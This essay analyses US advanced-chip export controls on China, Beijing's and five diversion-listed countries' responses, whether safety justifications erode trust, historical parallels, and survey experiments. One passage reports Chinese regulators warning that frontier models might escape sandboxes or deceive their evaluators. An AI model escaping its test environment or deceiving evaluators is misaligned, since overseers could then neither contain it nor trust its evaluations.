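The chips that train language models also help companies design drugs, forecast demand and recommend videos. Chinese officials conclude that a rule covering nearly every Chinese buyer cannot target weapons alone. An example with made-up numbers shows why that is plausible. Suppose the armed forces, weapons laboratories and police use 5 percent of China's advanced chips. If a shortage falls evenly on all users, civilians lose 95 of every 100 missing chips. If the government serves the armed forces first, which seems more likely, civilians lose all of them to begin with. When m is the military share of the chips and c is the cut in total supply, the armed forces then go short only if

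c > 1 − m

If the army's share of chips is 5 percent, the supply would have to fall by more than 95 percent to leave it short. Any small share gives a similar result, so controls that severe would do far more harm to everyone else.

American officials can reply that the danger lies in the models Chinese companies train, not in how many chips the army owns. Under military-civil fusion, the army could take over a model that Alibaba built for its own business, so a chip shortage at Alibaba weakens the army too. This is a serious answer, but American officials who give it concede much of what the Chinese officials claim, because it means the controls work by holding back civilian AI.

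The remaining dispute is whether Washington wants that result for its own sake. Chinese officials can point out that Sullivan called for the largest possible lead, and that Washington has set no condition China could meet to have the controls lifted. An American official could answer that a government trying to slow China's whole economy probably wouldn't have exempted recommender systems or let Chinese companies keep renting computing power inside the United States.

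China's own conduct also makes its complaint less convincing. Since 2014 Xi has promoted a "holistic" view of national security that covers the economy, culture and technology as well as defence. In October 2025 Beijing announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. This requirement closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Beijing suspended its requirement a month later, but has since drafted limits on exports of its own AI. Beijing could still be right about the American controls, but both governments now use security rules to gain an advantage in trade, so China's objection in principle is weaker than its objection to how much these rules cover.

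### Beijing's answer to the November rule

Two Chinese ministries condemned the remote-access rule on 17 November 2026, the day after its release. The Commerce Ministry said Washington had "generalised" (*fanhua*) the concept of national security, according to the Chinese text in 凤凰网's *美国限制远程获取先进半导体，商务部回应* (2026). Global Times, a state-run newspaper, translates the word literally in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, but uses "overstretching" in reporting the Foreign Ministry's complaint. Both words imply that national security has a proper scope. China has its own export control law and does not reject such controls in principle.

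The Commerce Ministry also accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It asked for talks and threatened countermeasures. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Long-arm jurisdiction is Beijing's usual term for American law that binds people abroad, and it fits the case of the Norwegian operator who must ask Washington before taking a Chinese tenant. In these remarks, neither ministry discussed the military uses the bureau had listed or mentioned AI safety.

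Both ministries also said the rule went against an understanding between the two sides, which the Commerce Ministry said the two presidents had reached. This complaint is about a broken promise, so it would stand even if Washington had no wish to contain China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain behind the 2025 trade truce, in which Washington held off new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. American officials had already complained that too few rare-earth magnets were arriving. They also presented the rule as closing loopholes, which would mean it was not a new restriction and broke no promise.

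Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, thought the consequences could depend on whether Beijing accepted that description. Beijing could retaliate simply by letting its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States expire on 27 November. The truce runs out in January, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

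Chen Hong, who directs an institute at East China Normal University, told Global Times that the bureau had issued the rule hastily. He called it part of a policy of "technological containment", but said that domestic pressure and power struggles between departments were driving that policy. Lawyers at the American firm WilmerHale also suspected that agencies had disagreed. If Chen is right, the controls could keep growing even if no one in Washington had a settled plan to contain China. That would do little to reassure Beijing, because Chinese concessions could not resolve a dispute between American departments.

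Investors expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. On the day of the statements, shares in the developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by as much as 6.5 percent and 6.8 percent respectively, while Semiconductor Manufacturing International, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 percent. The developers had much to lose, because before the rule the Institute for Progress had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

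Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that Beijing's main priority was to end China's dependence on the United States within two to three years. Beijing has reasons for this besides the controls, including a distrust of American hardware that led it to question Nvidia in 2025 about suspected backdoors.

### Chinese experts who accept the danger

Some of China's best-known AI thinkers believe AI could cause a catastrophe. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace this concern to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. They report that members of this community attended Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In February 2025 several of these members launched the China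 AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States.

Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In March 2024 Yao joined Western scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in stating that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. Amodei worries about much the same risks.

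Fu and Amodei differ more over how the rivalry affects safety. At a meeting in Paris in February 2025, Fu said that relations between China and the United States were getting worse just as the science was advancing, and that this was damaging efforts to manage the risks together. Amodei thinks safety partly depends on one side staying ahead. Someone who agrees with Fu can fear an AI catastrophe as much as Amodei does and still think the chip controls make one more likely.

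Singer and colleagues think these experts are sincere but doubt how much influence they have. The association mainly represents China abroad and does not seem set up to test Chinese models. The government's immediate priority is economic growth, and it probably backs the association because it wants a place in international discussions. The Carnegie study proposed treating the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July as an early test of how seriously China's leaders took the risks.

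At the conference, Premier Li Qiang, China's second most powerful official, called for a global framework for AI and proposed a new international organisation. He also said that the obstacles to progress included a shortage of chips and limits on the exchange of talent, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. So he publicly accepted the need to manage AI's risks while objecting to the controls. But he announced no limits on Chinese developers, so the speech is weak evidence that the leadership would put safety ahead of growth.

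Chinese companies have mostly discussed the controls as a practical problem. The head of DeepSeek complained about the chip bans. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that China need not worry about chips, because companies could combine many weaker ones. Huawei sells such chips, so Ren has a commercial interest in this claim. The charge that AI safety is a pretext for slowing China comes mainly from officials and state media, and none of the large Chinese AI developers appears to have made it publicly.

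Individual researchers have sometimes been blunter. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's statements against China were about 40 percent of his reason for leaving. He had chosen to work at a company known for its concern with safety, so he probably did not object to safety research itself.

### China's answer to the calls for a slowdown

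Amodei's essay of September 2026 made a proposal that combined caution about AI with the chip controls. On 14 September a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about the proposed slowdown and about Amodei's warning that the United States would be less secure if China moved ahead. The spokesman replied that threat narratives, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to an account in the Indian Express by Poe Zhao, an analyst who writes about Chinese technology. Chinese media went further and called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", as NDTV reported.

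Zhao reads the ministry's reply as an objection to how Amodei framed the issue. The reply took no position on any particular method of slowing down. He points out that the essay paired the slowdown with measures that would preserve the American lead: blocking chip sales to China, restricting distillation and preventing the theft of model weights. Beijing will therefore probably judge such a proposal by its effect on the competition as well as on safety. This is one analyst's interpretation of a short answer, but the ministry had little reason to dispute the risks themselves, because other parts of the Chinese government were writing about them that month.

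On 1 September China's cyberspace regulator warned that frontier models might get around sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them. The national committee that sets cybersecurity standards had listed similar dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, including models that improve themselves or deceive their evaluators. On 18 September, four days after the Foreign Ministry's reply, the committee asked for comments on a guide to developing AI agents securely.

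These documents are guidance, which a developer can ignore. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer an AI service to the public. Regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms behind such a service. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators a continuing right to work inside a laboratory during training, but no outside evaluator has that right in China. A Chinese company that trained a dangerous model and kept it for internal use would seem to fall largely outside these rules.

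China's regulators have thus accepted much of the American view of AI's risks, while its diplomats rejected a slowdown that came with chip controls. Beijing does not appear to have said whether it would accept a slowdown on equal terms. It did agree later that month to a regular dialogue with Washington on AI. Zhao thinks the most practical subjects are reports of incidents, agents that nobody can control, and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups. Neither government would have to give up chips or an advantage to discuss these subjects.

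### Five countries on the diversion list

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need American licences for a different reason. Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026) quotes the bureau as concerned that equipment is reaching other countries and companies without permission. The bureau does not claim that the five countries would use the chips to threaten anyone.

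| Country | Who responded | What they offered | What they wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | Prime minister and digital minister | To help American officials check how companies use the chips | "Trusted access" for legitimate businesses |
| Malaysia | Trade minister and second finance minister | To comply, and to tell data centres to refuse blacklisted firms | Clearer rules and a list of chip importers |
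| Indonesia | Communications minister and economic ministry | Stricter checks on data-centre customers | Talks on licensing and continued access |
| Thailand | Vice commerce minister | Action against companies that re-export chips | Talks to make sure chips arrive |
| Brazil | Officials who did not give their names | Nothing in public | No decision on whether to negotiate or contest the rule |

Singapore has the closest connection to the scandal behind the rule, because Megaspeed, the chip buyer under American criminal investigation, is a Singapore company. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that American officials could come and check how companies used their chips. But he added that "we are not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries", according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*. He said that companies in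 Singapore must still respect foreign controls and that the government would act against any that used the country to evade them, citing the rule of law and Singapore's reputation as a business hub.

Most of the trade that worries US officials never physically enters Singapore. The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments* reports that customers billed there provided 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the third quarter of 2024, while goods shipped there accounted for less than 1 percent. Singapore can inspect the companies that place such orders, but it cannot inspect servers in a Malaysian warehouse.

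Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025. Its Home Affairs Ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said that Supermicro, an American server maker, had also provided very little information. She added, in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. Within two days of the rule's release, Singapore and the United States agreed to work on arrangements for access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

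Malaysia has more to lose, because data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The bank CIMB estimated that the rule could cut Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, assuming that data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of construction is postponed. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg on 25 November, "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Before the rule came out, the trade ministry had promised that Malaysia would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls, as ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports.

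Malaysia found that promise hard to keep. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that "We do not even know who is importing these chips". The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked Washington for a list. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country, but the permit only helps if customs officers know which chips came in. Washington could read Johari's admission as proof that the risk of diversion is real. Malaysians could reply that Nvidia and the American government know more about the buyers than Malaysia does.

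Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, defended her country by telling The Jakarta Post that it was nonaligned but a friend of the United States, and that it used the chips in accordance with international law (*RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs*, 2026). Ten days later she announced that ministries would agree on a common position, data centres would have to know their customers and what those customers were computing, and the government would discuss licences with Washington (Jawa Pos, *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah*, 2026).

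The Jakarta Post's editorial *Chip diplomacy* (2026) was blunter, warning that the rivalry between Washington and Beijing could make Indonesia "collateral damage". Some Indonesian officials had held a similar view before the rule. Juwita (2026), in *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*, reported a complaint in July that other countries were turning technology chokepoints into weapons.

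Thailand's response was practical. Kirida Bhaopichitr, the vice minister for commerce, promised to scrutinise data centres that import high-end chips. She also warned that new projects without American approval might never be finished, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. A central bank spokeswoman told the Thai press that Washington had asked for more paperwork but had not banned exports, the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported. An officer of the Thai data-centre association told the same outlet that the timing was lucky, because Thailand had only just begun allocating electricity to new data centres and their operators could still seek fewer Chinese customers.

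Brazil's government does not appear to have taken a public position. Unnamed officials said it might negotiate or contest the rule but was not greatly worried, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*. They also recognised that US control over chip supply gives Washington great influence. *Entre Washington e Pequim*, a commentary by the director of a Brazilian institute (Antonelli, 2026), accepts the American security argument as serious but objects that the listing signals distrust and makes Brazil's decisions about its own infrastructure depend on a foreign power.

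### Restricted for what someone else might do

China needs licences because of what Washington fears it would do with the chips, while Malaysia needs them because it might fail to stop smuggling. Malaysia can in principle address this by registering imports, inspecting data centres and punishing smugglers, and the bureau will take such efforts into account when it considers applications. China has no comparable way to become less of a rival. Malaysia's efforts, however, only improve the chances of each application and do not by themselves take the country off the list.

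China disputes the American motive, but the five have less reason to, since even a rule with a purely military purpose would have to deal with smuggling through third countries. They can object instead that the burden is unfair. An honest data-centre company in Jakarta must wait for a licence because a company in Singapore may have lied about its servers. The Jakarta company cannot prevent such lies, and an American-owned competitor next door doesn't need the same licence.

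Washington can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that countries that host data centres earn money from them and decide how closely to inspect them. Governments already require banks to know their customers to prevent money laundering, and honest customers bear some of the cost. Meutya borrowed the banking term "know your customer" for her own plan. The comparison has one weakness, which is that governments largely agreed the banking standards among themselves, while the bureau wrote the chip rule alone and put it into force before foreign companies could comment.

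Four days after the rule appeared, President Trump gave the five another reason for suspicion. The Jakarta Post's editorial reports that he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas, because he wanted to bring more of them home. The bureau treats American-owned data centres as safer than local ones, so a government worried only about diversion would have little reason to discourage American companies from building in Indonesia. If Trump carries out the threat, Indonesians could reasonably conclude that Washington also wants the industry for itself.

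The five governments have mostly cooperated so far, but in the statements described here, none of them endorses the American view of China or presents the rule as protection against dangerous AI. They promise to comply, ask for chips and continue to work with Beijing. On the day he offered to help American officials with their checks, Wong said that Southeast Asian governments had agreed to China's proposal to make 2027 a year of AI cooperation between the region and China.

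## Whether mixed reasons cost trust

Chinese officials see the chip controls as an attempt to hold China back, and they probably would even if nobody had defended the controls on AI safety grounds. Some people who want an international agreement on AI worry that the safety argument deepens this suspicion. If Americans say a policy protects everyone, and it also keeps the United States ahead, China may stop believing what they say about the dangers of AI as well as about the policy.

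A country that cannot buy chips will probably trust the supplier less whatever reason it hears. The worry is justified only if adding a safety reason to a competitive policy lowers trust further than denial alone would. Suppose that someone could measure, from 0 to 10, how far Chinese officials rely on American promises about AI, and got these invented results:

| American policy | Reason given | Trust |
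| --- | --- | --- |
| Sells chips freely | None needed | 6 |
| Denies chips | Competition | 3 |
| Denies chips | Competition and safety | 2.5 |
| Denies chips | Safety only | 4 |

Here denial for competitive reasons lowers trust by 3 points, and adding the safety reason lowers it by another half point. Comparing only free sales with the mixed policy would show a drop of 3.5 points, but not how much of it came from the safety reason. The last row shows how much trust Washington could regain by giving up the competitive reason. The safety reason might instead raise trust, since Chinese regulators accept much of the American account of the risks.

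The two reasons usually come from different people. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not cite accidents or loss of control as reasons for the rules, while Amodei and other supporters talk about both. But sometimes one official gives both reasons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese listener could take this as a real fear of cyberattacks or as one more argument for staying ahead.

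### How a safety reason could do harm

Chinese officials may treat the safety claim as cover for a competitive aim. Suppose that an official in Beijing sees a 20 percent chance that Washington sincerely fears an AI catastrophe. Let a be the chance that a sincere government would give the safety reason, and b the chance that an insincere one would. After hearing the reason, the official should put the chance of sincerity at

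0.2a ÷ (0.2a + 0.8b)

If both kinds of government are equally likely to talk about safety, because doing so commits them to nothing, the estimate stays at 20 percent. The official ignores the claim but trusts Washington no less than before. Trust falls only if insincere governments are more likely to use the argument. For example, if a sincere government uses it with probability a = 0.5 and an insincere one with probability b = 0.8, the estimate drops to about 14 percent.

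So critics of the safety argument need to show that Beijing sees it as a sign of bad faith, not just that Beijing discounts it. Beijing might see it that way, because a government that feared a catastrophe would presumably restrict its own laboratories too, and Washington has done little to restrict American ones. Discounting the argument could also do harm later, if Chinese officials who have learned to ignore American warnings ignore one that is urgent and true.

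China may also doubt that Washington would lift the controls if China did what it asked. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) argues that a threat can fail even if the target believes it, because the target must also believe that it can escape the punishment by complying. The steps a government takes to make its threat more believable make its promise of restraint less believable, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book on coercion, reports that American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts.

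He gives several reasons why a target may expect punishment whatever it does, and all of them apply to chips:

- The government making the threat may have other demands. Washington wants to keep chips from China's army and also wants a lead, so a concession on safety would leave both of those reasons in place.
- Someone else may impose the punishment. Congress can tighten controls that a president has agreed to relax. The Korea Times reports that the Senate has put the Match Act into its annual defence bill. The act would press Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China as Washington does.
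- Compliance may reveal something that invites new demands. Inspectors in Chinese data centres would learn which chips China has and where, and Washington could use that knowledge to design the next rule.

South Africa under apartheid is Pauly's closest parallel to a policy with mixed reasons. In the 1970s and 1980s, foreign governments pressed it both to give up its nuclear weapons programme and to end apartheid. Its leaders concluded that giving up the weapons would bring no relief from sanctions, so they kept building them. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two demands until Congress passed broad sanctions over apartheid. The demand to end apartheid was just, but while it remained in place, foreign governments could not offer sanctions relief in return for nuclear disarmament alone.

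Iraq's leaders reached a similar view in the 1990s, when Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". By contrast, the Obama administration told Iran that their talks covered its nuclear programme, not its missiles or foreign policy, and Iran obtained relief from certain sanctions in the 2015 deal. The United States left that deal three years later, so any government that bargains with Washington has reason to ask how long relief would last.

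Some invented probabilities show which reason does the damage. Suppose that China met every safety demand. If safety were the only reason for the controls, it might see an 80 percent chance that Washington would lift them. If the lead were the only reason, it might see a 10 percent chance. If Washington holds both reasons, must be satisfied on each, and decides them independently, the chance is

0.8 × 0.1 = 8 percent

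Giving both reasons damages trust far more than giving safety alone, but hardly more than giving only the US lead as the reason. Doubts about whether the controls would be lifted are therefore a strong argument against adding a competitive reason to a safety policy, but a weak one against adding a safety reason to a competitive policy. Amodei and other safety advocates have done the latter, because the controls already existed when most of these advocates began defending them.

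Pauly's theory is also limited here because it covers threats that come with demands, and the chip controls mostly deny China chips without asking it to do anything. So the assurance dilemma matters mainly to people who hope to use the controls to bargain.

The remaining risk is to the people who argue for safety. Zilan Qian has warned that a Chinese scientist who proposes limits on AI can look like an ally of Washington. An American scientist who does the same may find that Chinese colleagues no longer trust that her concern is sincere. This could happen even if Beijing's opinion of Washington stayed the same. But the losses would leave little evidence, because they would consist of unanswered invitations and requests for advice that were never made.

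### Earlier supplier clubs

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their exports to communist countries through CoCom, an informal committee in Paris. Most NATO members and Japan belonged, and each had a veto. Europeans often suspected that the Americans used the security lists to protect American companies. Members could ask the committee for exceptions to sell listed products. The United States argued for the strictest lists, but in the 1970s it came to request the most exceptions.

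The worst quarrel came in 1982, over a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to western Europe. President Reagan forbade European companies to supply equipment made under American licences. He cited martial law in Poland, but his officials also argued that the gas would make Europe dependent on Moscow and earn the Soviet Union hard currency. European governments pointed out that the United States had ended its embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before. Britain and France told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan dropped the ban in November.

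The Europeans' suspicion led them to refuse to follow one US policy, but they stayed in CoCom and in 1984 agreed on new computer controls. Unlike an excluded state, they had a veto and shared an enemy with the United States. The Soviet Union, which CoCom excluded, copied IBM's computers and stole Western technology on a large scale. It would probably have done so whatever reason CoCom had given, since nobody had claimed that the controls would benefit the Soviet Union.

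India's dispute with Washington over rocket engines is closer to the chip case, because the stated reason was a danger to the whole world. In 1991 the Soviet agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India two cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and the knowledge to build more. India wanted the engines to launch heavy satellites. In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on Glavkosmos and India's space agency. Washington cited the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that try to stop the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons.

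Indian engineers found this hard to believe. Liquid hydrogen boils at about −253 °C, so a missile that used it could not be kept fuelled and ready to launch for long. They also remembered that the American company General Dynamics had offered to sell India such engines. American officials could answer that much space rocket technology is also useful in missiles, and that the regime's guidelines covered both. In 1993 Russia agreed to deliver engines without the knowledge to make them. That September the United States opened part of the commercial launch market to Russian rockets, which made the affair look even more like a commercial bargain.

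India started its own cryogenic engine programme in 1994. The first flight failed in 2010, and an Indian cryogenic engine first helped put a satellite into orbit in January 2014. India joined the missile regime in 2016, after the United States had agreed to trade with it in civilian nuclear technology and had supported its membership. In July 2025, a rocket with an Indian cryogenic engine launched a radar satellite that NASA and India's space agency had built together. So the suspicion did not last, or at least did not stop India from accepting the rules that the United States had used against it. Access and membership probably did more to restore trust than any change in the stated reason.

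The engine dispute may also have hurt the standing of nonproliferation in India. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, defended India's nuclear tests in an essay against "nuclear apartheid", his term for rules that let a few states keep what they denied to others. But India had been making that complaint since the 1960s, so the dispute can at most have strengthened it.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, tried to remove the suspicion by changing the stated purpose. Under its founding document, it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Russia, once CoCom's main target, was a founding member. China opened a dialogue with the group in 2004 but never joined.

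The promise itself probably did not create trust, because it did not work on China as it did on Russia. Russia also had a seat and a veto, which China lacked. Each member still decides for itself what to export, and the United States kept restricting sales to China of chip-making equipment that other members sold there. Congress's auditors found in 2002 that the United States was the only member worried about those sales. Chinese officials could see that US policy toward China had continued despite the change of wording.

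In all these cases, governments' later actions seem to have depended more on access and a vote than on the reasons they heard. But there are only a few cases, and the excluded states differed in many other ways. For example, Russia in 1996 was poor and wanted Western help, while China in 2004 was growing fast.

### Curbs and cooperation by date

China has mostly kept discussing AI risks soon after each tightening of the controls, which suggests that new controls haven't destroyed its trust.

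| Period | American restrictions | AI diplomacy between the two countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 to February 2023 | First chip rule, 7 October | Both endorse a call for responsible military AI at The Hague, 16 February |
| October to November 2023 | Tighter chip rule, 17 October | Both sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, 1 November; presidents agree to AI talks, 15 November |
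| May 2024 | Higher tariffs on Chinese goods, 14 May | First official AI talks, Geneva, 14 May |
| September 2024 | Controls on quantum computers and some chip-making tools, 6 September | China declines to endorse a plan for military AI in Seoul, 10 September |
| November to December 2024 | Controls on memory and about 140 companies, 2 December | Presidents affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons, 16 November |
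| September 2026 | Most existing controls stay in place | New dialogue on AI risks and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule, 16 November | By the American account, presidents agree on human involvement in military AI decisions, 19 November |

China signed the Bletchley Declaration 15 days after the United States tightened its chip controls in 2023. In February 2025, weeks after the Biden administration's last controls, it also signed a declaration at the Paris AI summit that the United States refused to sign. The exception is Seoul, where China refused to sign, but it may simply have disliked the text.

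The dates are close partly by coincidence. Three of the presidents' meetings took place around the Asia-Pacific summit, which usually falls in November, and Washington has issued most of its large chip rules between October and December. A joint statement also requires little of the governments that make it. None of these texts allowed laboratory inspections or obliged either government to give up a system it wanted. They show that Beijing will still agree to such texts under tighter controls, but not that it trusts Washington enough for an agreement that requires significant concessions.

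Chip controls and AI safety were most closely linked at the US-China talks in Geneva. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) says that Beijing complained there about the controls, while the Americans raised China's possible misuse of AI and the need for safety measures, a concern that partly justified the controls. Former Biden officials have said that China tied progress on AI safety to easing the controls, according to a South China Morning Post article republished by The Korea Times. The two governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

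The Diplomat saw a possible bargain in this: China could regain access to advanced chips by taking convincing steps on safety, such as letting testers attack its models to find weaknesses. But it doubted that Washington would keep its side. On the day of the talks, Biden had raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars, solar cells and medical products, which have nothing to do with AI safety. This illustrates the assurance dilemma, because each restriction imposed for another purpose makes it harder to believe that good conduct on AI would persuade Washington to ease its controls.

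China then made a safety commitment without getting the relief it had asked for. In May 2024 The Diplomat noted that the United States had publicly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and that China had said nothing. Six months later, after Biden met Xi in Lima, both governments published that commitment. Washington added its controls on memory 16 days afterwards. A Chinese official could have concluded that cooperating on safety brings no goodwill on chips. They could also have judged the statement worthwhile anyway, because an accidental nuclear war would kill Chinese people too.

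By September 2026 both sides were keeping chips and safety apart. Before the Washington summit, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent discussed AI risks in New York. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, attended and said nobody raised export controls. He also said Washington had taken national-security controls "off the table" in the trade talks. China's Foreign Ministry listed eight results of the summit, including the AI dialogue, and did not mention the controls.

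The mixed agenda at Geneva in 2024 led to one meeting, while the separate agenda of 2026 led to a standing dialogue. This fits Pauly's advice to separate demands, but there are other explanations. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, told the South China Morning Post that Beijing had grown more confident about making its own chips. Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden, so his silence may mean that he needed American chips less, not that he trusted Washington more. Paul Triolo thought that pressure at home kept both governments from admitting anything that looked like a concession. The dispute also surfaced elsewhere when Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the summit that the two countries should not "adopt a defensive posture towards each other" on AI.

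The November remote-access rule was the hardest test of this separation. The Commerce Department released it on a Monday, and Chinese ministries protested the next day. That Thursday, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug at the airport and a friendly exchange before the talks, with the chip dispute still unresolved.

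On the Friday, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. At one point he said the agreement covered "any military decisions", and at another only the launch of a "major military operation", which would leave out most of what an army does. He said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, though in the same interview he called for the United States to keep its lead. He spoke only for the American side, and Beijing might describe a narrower promise.

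If the account is right, a new restriction did not stop an agreement on AI three days later. But diplomats usually settle such points weeks before a summit, so Beijing may have decided before it saw the rule. The September dialogue will be a better test, because it requires officials to keep meeting and to tell each other about failures. Bessent, who led the American side in New York, did not mention any sessions of the dialogue in the interview AsiaOne reported.

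The controls have not silenced Chinese safety experts. Andrew Yao and others signed their joint statement with Western scientists in March 2024, five months after the second chip rule. The China AI Safety and Development Association started in February 2025, two months after the controls on memory, and Chinese regulators were still adding to their guidance on dangerous models in 2026. These experts might have had more influence without the controls, but nobody can observe that.

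### What survey experiments measured

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and then ask them all the same question. Because the groups are random, a clear difference in their answers must come from the information. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2022) reports three such experiments in China, each with about 3,000 internet users. Respondents were asked whether China should raise or lower its trade barriers, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher numbers mean more open trade. Some first read that the United States had raised its own barriers.

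| Survey | Fall in average support for open trade | Wanted higher barriers, without the reminder | Wanted higher barriers, with the reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2019 | about 0.7 points | 13% | 26% |
| July and August 2019 | 0.7 points | 53% | 68% |
| April and May 2021 | 0.9 points | 52% | 70% |

The reminder had much the same effect under Trump and under Biden. Real events seem to have mattered more. Between the first two surveys, the United States raised tariffs sharply and restricted Huawei, and average support for open trade fell by about 2 points even among people who saw no reminder. Steinberg and Tan also found that people mostly reacted by becoming less willing to trade with any country, not just the United States.

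In parallel experiments on technology, respondents who read about American restrictions on high-tech products were much less likely to favour cooperation with foreign companies. This finding, the closest to the case of chip controls, suggests that restrictions alone can reduce support for cooperation even with countries that did not impose them. It does not show that they reduce support for cooperation on AI safety, where, unlike in business, both sides may fear the same accident.

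Steinberg and Tan also tested something close to motive. In the second survey, one group of Chinese respondents read that the United States had raised barriers against all its major partners, and another read that it had hit China hardest and spared others. Average support for open trade was 3.64 in the first group and 3.50 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). But both groups had lived through a year of trade war and probably already knew that China was the main target.

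Respondents who read that China belonged to the World Trade Organization were a quarter of a point more favourable to open trade. In the second survey, adding that countries which raised tariffs in response would break the organization's rules restored 0.4 points of the lost support. These reminders were about China's duties, so they show that people respect a common rule, not that they believe an American explanation. Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg studied explanations more directly, in experiments on how people in Germany, Britain and the United States judge international organisations. Statements by governments and civil society groups changed opinion more than statements by the organisations themselves, and criticism changed it more than praise. If Chinese citizens respond in the same way, Beijing's criticism of Washington's reasons will affect their opinion more than Washington's own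 account of them.

*The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion* (Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg, 2020) reports an experiment on how Chinese internet users reacted to American threats over China's currency policy. The threats could reduce support for changing the policy, because people revised their views of who would gain from the change. National identity explained the result less well. Someone who reasoned this way about AI would conclude that if Washington wants Chinese laboratories to slow down, a slowdown must be good for Washington, and the safety claim would then look like a cover for American interests.

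The best evidence on assurances comes from *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021), which asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some read that China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam for five years, and others that it had gone on to demand more. Reading that China had kept the bargain raised belief in its assurances by about a third of a point on a five-point scale and made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. It did not make China's threat less believable. When respondents read that China was the stronger power in the region, they believed its threats more and its assurances less.

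This supports Pauly's argument, with the roles reversed. A powerful country's threats work better if it has a record of stopping when others comply. Washington has eased chip controls on China more than once in return for rare earths or a share of the revenue, but never because China became more careful with AI. Chinese officials therefore have no precedent for expecting that more care would get the controls eased.

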